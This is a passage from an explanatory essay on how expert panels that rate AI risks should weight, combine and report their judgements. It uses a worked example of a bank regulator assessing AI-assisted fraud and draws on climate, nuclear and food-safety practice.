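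The nearest attempt uses language models in place of human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight several models' answers separately for each subject. Equal weights did well when all the models were strong. Cooke's weights helped most when some models were unreliable only in certain subjects, because the method could reduce those models' influence in those subjects alone. A panel on 24 AI risks has a similar problem, since someone who is accurate about cyberattacks may not be accurate about discrimination.

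Separate seed questions for each risk would take a lot of the experts' time. Experts in the 272-expert study rated about eight risks each. Ten seed questions per risk, with three values per question, would add about 240 numbers to each expert's questionnaire. Starting with one risk and a panel that already makes short-term forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, would be easier.

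### Choosing forecasters by their record

Organisers can also weight or select people by their results in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters were selected from the participants in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran over several years. Colson and Cooke point out that choosing them amounts to giving zero weight to the other 98% of participants.

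A tournament record usually covers many more questions than a seed test, so luck affects it less. But most of those questions are about other subjects, such as elections and wars, and superforecasters, who are skilled at them, still underestimated AI progress. A seed test is short but can be about AI. An organiser could use tournament records to exclude poor forecasters and a few seed questions to check that the others know about AI.

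Either kind of record is probably a better guide than reputation. Cooke writes in Resources, an online magazine, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. The 272-expert study, like most surveys of AI researchers, chose its participants by their jobs and publications.

Tournaments usually rank people by Brier score, which Colson and Cooke advise against. They give the example of an expert who says 50% for every toss of an unfamiliar coin. The expert's Brier score is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the score doesn't show that 50% was a poor forecast in the first case. This is a good reason not to judge one expert's calibration by the Brier score alone. It matters less for comparing experts, because after 100 heads a colleague who said 90% for heads each time would score 0.01 and the first expert would score 0.25, where lower is better.

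### Why a vulnerability rating can't earn a weight

A rating of 4 out of 5 for banking has no true value to compare it with, so organisers can't use it to score an expert's calibration. They could still weight vulnerability ratings by how well each expert answers seed questions on another subject, such as fraud losses, but they would have to assume that people who predict fraud losses well also use the words "highly vulnerable" well. Weighting people by how close they are to the panel's median would be worse, because it would reward agreement whether or not the panel was right.

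The regulator's redesigned question, about the share of telephone impersonation attempts that succeed, does have an answer. To use it in the classical model, the regulator would ask experts for 5%, 50% and 95% values for that share in 2030. The seed questions could ask for next quarter's share at several kinds of bank and for several kinds of fraud, so the results would be less likely to depend on a single cause.

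Suppose Erik answers 2%, 8% and 20%, and Dana answers 14%, 18% and 25%. The regulator defines "highly vulnerable" as a share of at least 15%. If the probability within each interval is spread evenly, Erik gives banks a 24% chance of being at least highly vulnerable and Dana gives them 84%. The pooled chance is 54% with equal weights and 33% with the original weights of 84% for Erik and 16% for Dana. If Dana's three surprises had a single cause and her weight should be 35%, the pooled chance is 45%.

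## How should a panel's judgements be reported?

Before deciding how much weight each expert deserves, organisers have to decide whether to combine the answers at all. Suppose the banking regulator asks 12 experts for the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost the country's banks more than $1 billion next year. They answer

1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 14%, 50%, 60% and 80%

The mean is 20% and the median is 6.5%. The regulator could publish the mean, the median or all 12 answers.

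### When an average describes nobody

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued against combining answers from rival theories. In the example, nine experts think that criminals will attack banks one at a time, so losses will stay moderate. The other three think that most banks rely on the same voice check, so a tool that beats it at one bank will beat it at nearly all of them. The mean of 20% falls between the two groups' answers and follows from neither theory. Morgan warns that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. He prefers to show the range of answers.

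Keith and Morgan had faced this problem in the 1990s, when they asked 16 American climate scientists how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most expected roughly 2 to 4 °C, but one expected far less than 1 °C and was quite sure of it. Averaging his estimate with the others would have lowered the panel's figure slightly and hidden that he rejected their account of the climate.

An equal-weight average also uses the share of experts who hold a theory as the probability that the theory is right. A quarter of the regulator's panel believes in the shared weakness, so that theory gets a quarter of the weight. If the regulator had invited equal numbers from each camp, and each camp's average answer had stayed the same, the mean would have been 34%. Morgan says that organisers usually want someone from every major school of thought, rather than the representative sample a pollster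 would recruit. The average then depends on how many people they happened to invite from each school.

Morgan warns most firmly against averaging experts' answers before they go into a non-linear model, where doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the output. For example, suppose one expert expects a bank to face 1,000 suspicious payments a day, another expects 9,000, and the bank's staff can check 6,000. The average forecast is 5,000, which suggests that staff could check every payment. If the analyst instead runs the model separately for each expert, the first run leaves no payments unchecked and the second leaves 3,000, an average of 1,500 a day.

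### When a decision needs one number

One reason to combine the experts' distributions is to summarise the information they provide. Clemen and Winkler (1999) say that organisers use multiple experts to obtain as much information as possible. The average is also safer than one expert picked at random. As explained earlier, its squared error is always lower than the experts' average squared error, here by 0.068 whether or not the banks lose $1 billion.

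That guarantee offers less when the panel is split, because one group is certain to do better than the mean. If the loss doesn't happen, all nine low answers will have been better than the mean, and if it does, all three high ones will have been. Using the mean still protects the regulator from choosing the wrong group.

A cheap enough precaution is worth taking whichever expert is right, so the regulator doesn't need a combined figure for it. A more expensive one is harder to judge. Suppose she can prevent the loss for $150 million by making banks telephone customers before large transfers. This is worth doing only if the chance of the loss is above 15%. Three experts' answers would justify the expense and nine wouldn't. The mean would justify it, but the median wouldn't. She then has to decide how much to believe each theory, and others can check that decision only if she uses explicit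 weights.

Combining ratings therefore makes most sense when the experts share a theory and differ mainly in their estimates, or when someone has to make a decision that depends on the disputed question. Otherwise it is better to report each camp's ratings separately and look for evidence that could settle the disagreement. Publishing the individual answers is useful in both cases, because readers who dislike the organisers' average can calculate their own.

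### How climate, nuclear and food-safety bodies do it

The IPCC has its authors grade evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If every expert on a panel has read the same two papers and drawn the same conclusion, agreement is high but the evidence is still limited, and a mark of consensus alone would show only the agreement. Many ratings of AI vulnerability would probably receive the same two grades.

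Where the authors have enough confidence to give a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) does the same, but with different ranges:

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |

The IPCC's probability ranges overlap, so an event with a 3% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For EFSA it is neither, because EFSA uses "extremely unlikely" for 1–5%. A panel rating AI risks needs to say whose definitions it is using if it uses these terms.

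A consensus text can make experts look more certain than they are. In 2006, Morgan and two colleagues published interviews with 24 atmospheric and climate scientists about how much airborne particles cool the planet. Many of them gave much wider ranges than the IPCC had shown in its 2001 summary. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents suggest.

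The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept individual judgements on record in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, but the supporting volumes also give each expert's answers and reasoning, identified by a letter instead of a name. An engineer who distrusts an average can therefore check the answers behind it.

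EFSA's 2014 guidance on elicitation separates a short report of the results, for the people who use them, from a longer technical document that records the procedure and the experts' judgements. Readers can find out who took part but not who gave which answer. This protects experts from pressure by employers or funders while still letting other analysts check the calculations.

Saeri and colleagues similarly name most of the participants in the 272-expert study but don't link them to their answers. Their supplement prints three to five comments on each risk, chosen partly because they reflect views that several experts held. But the comments carry no letter or number for the expert, which can mislead readers. One comment, about criminals buying AI tools that automate attacks, appears word for word under three different risks. Readers can recognise that one person wrote it because the wording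 is identical, but they can't tell how many of the other comments share an author, or what rating each author gave. Printing a letter for the expert beside each comment, along with the rating, would solve both problems without revealing any names.

Publishing individual answers also helps later researchers. When Lorenz and Fritz looked for human panels to compare with their language models, they needed studies that published each expert's estimates, ideally with written reasons. They say suitable studies are scarce.

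### What readers make of "very likely"

Most reporting conventions are based more on experience than on tests. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of elicitation method. There is more research on how readers interpret the results.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms in a 2009 experiment with 223 people, who read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, and varied widely between people. Giving people the table of definitions didn't solve the problem.

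In 2014, Budescu's team reported a larger experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. They came closer to the intended meanings, and distinguished better between the terms, when the sentence itself contained the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

If a panel uses a phrase to mean at least 90% and a reader takes it to mean 70%, the reader thinks the event has a 30% chance of not happening, at least three times what the panel intended. Readers of AI risk assessments probably interpret "highly vulnerable" no more accurately, because it has no official range that organisers could print beside it. The closest substitute they could print is the number of experts who chose each level.

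### Do ranges and disagreement cost trust?

Organisers may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants saw a single figure, a figure with a numerical range, or a figure with a statement in words that the true value might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A range such as "5–14%" is therefore a better choice than "around 8%, though this is uncertain". However, these experiments concerned facts such as unemployment and migration, and forecasts of AI harm may be different.

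Stating a probability can increase trust. In a 2012 experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants decided whether to treat roads to prevent ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

Disagreement between experts is harder to present. In 2011, Laure Cabantous and colleagues published an experiment in which American insurers set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some insurers read that two groups of advisers agreed on a range for the probability of a loss. Others read that the two groups gave different precise figures. The insurers charged more in both cases than when they had a single agreed probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the advisers disagreed than when they agreed on a range, though for fires they charged less.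 The insurers were also more likely to attribute disagreement to the advisers' incompetence, and a shared range to the difficulty of the problem.

Members of the public can react in the same way. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked people why experts disagree. Those with less education and weaker reasoning skills were more likely to blame incompetence, while others were more likely to mention the complexity of the subject. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that, across many experiments, ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones.

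This is a reason to explain disagreement rather than hide it. If the regulator publishes only "answers ranged from 1% to 80%", readers may well conclude that her experts don't know what they are doing. If she adds that the answer depends on whether banks share one weak voice check, readers can see that the experts disagree about something that someone could investigate. Some loss of trust may also be justified. If nobody on the panel believes the 20% average, readers who learn this are right to rely on it less.

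Showing a full probability distribution helps some readers and confuses others. In 1987, Harald Ibrekk and Morgan tested nine kinds of chart on well-educated people with little technical training. No chart was best for every purpose. Some people who saw only a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that a quantity is below each value, badly misjudged the mean. Knowing some statistics didn't help much. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing the cumulative curve above an ordinary probability curve and marking the mean on both.

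Dots may be easier to read than curves. Matthew Kay and colleagues (2016) showed people predictions of when a bus would arrive, as either a smooth curve or a row of stacked dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. People's probability estimates varied a little less with the dots. For a small panel, organisers can draw one dot for each expert's answer, but they need to tell readers that these dots don't stand for equally likely outcomes.

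### Rewriting "experts agree the finance sector is highly vulnerable"

When the 272-expert study came out, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) described AI as a "severe threat" to the financial sector, although the experts had rated each sector's vulnerability, not the severity of the harm to it. Saying that experts agree the finance sector is highly vulnerable would be more accurate, but would still leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

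Suppose the regulator's organisers ask 60 experts how vulnerable banks and insurers are to AI-assisted fraud:

| Rating | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5, extremely vulnerable | 13 |
| 4, highly | 26 |
| 3, moderately | 6 |
| 2, minimally | 6 |
| 1, not at all | 1 |
| Don't know | 8 |

The median is 4, so a chart of medians would show finance as "highly vulnerable". A fuller statement would be:

> Of the 60 experts asked, 52 gave a rating and eight answered "don't know". Thirteen rated banks and insurers extremely vulnerable to AI-assisted fraud, 26 highly, six moderately, six minimally and one not at all. The organisers had decided in advance to claim agreement only if at least 90% of ratings were within one level of the median. Only 87% were, so the panel did not reach agreement. Experts who gave high ratings mostly argued that cloned voices and live fake video defeat the checks firms use to approve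 payments. Those who gave low ratings mostly argued that large firms can afford to improve their defences as quickly as criminals improve their attacks.

By the organisers' own rule, the original sentence was wrong to claim agreement. The same ratings would have exactly met a rule requiring 75% of raters to choose "highly" or "extremely", so the statement has to include the rule.

The invented reasons resemble real ones from the 272-expert study. One expert on fraud pointed to personalised scams and realistic live video. Another, writing about cyberattacks, thought that organisations had some chance if they could expand their defences as fast as attackers expand their attacks, but that the average person had none.

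The 39 high ratings are 75% of the 52 raters but only 65% of all 60 experts. The "don't know" answers also show whether the panel could answer the question. In the flame-retardant study, experts could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". They wanted those options and thought the distinction very important. Having studied a question and found the evidence poor is different from never having studied it.

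Even a short headline such as "Three-quarters of experts who gave a rating call finance highly or extremely vulnerable to AI fraud" can be accurate. Organisers can also show the counts in a small bar chart, like the ones the 272 experts saw between rounds.

### Rewriting an average probability

The regulator's other result, from the panel of 12, might appear in the press as "Experts see a 20% chance of $1 billion in AI fraud". She could publish this instead:

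Twelve experts estimated the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost the country's banks more than $1 billion next year. They answered 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 14%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The mean is 20% and the median is 6.5%, but no expert gave an answer between 14% and 50%. The nine experts who gave the lower answers expect separate attacks on individual banks. The other three believe that most banks rely on the same voice check and that one tool could defeat it everywhere. The regulator has not yet established how many banks use that check.

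The last sentence is the most useful to anyone who has to act on the result, because it identifies a fact that could change one camp's view. The regulator can establish that fact by asking the banks.

When experts spread points over several levels of harm, a report needs more than a list of single probabilities. Suppose every member of one panel gives 50 points to "substantial" harm and 50 to "severe". In another panel, half the experts give all 100 points to "substantial" and the other half give all 100 to "severe". Both panels have the same average distribution, although everyone on the first is unsure and everyone on the second is certain.

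Saeri and colleagues publish average distributions of this kind for each risk. They note that the experts gave substantial probability to both the middle levels and the catastrophic one, and take this to suggest uncertainty about how large the harm will be. The averages can't show that, because experts who were each sure of a different level could produce the same averages. A table with one row for each expert would distinguish the two explanations. For weapons and cyberattacks, it would have 84 rows of five numbers for each scenario and fit on a few pages of the supplement.
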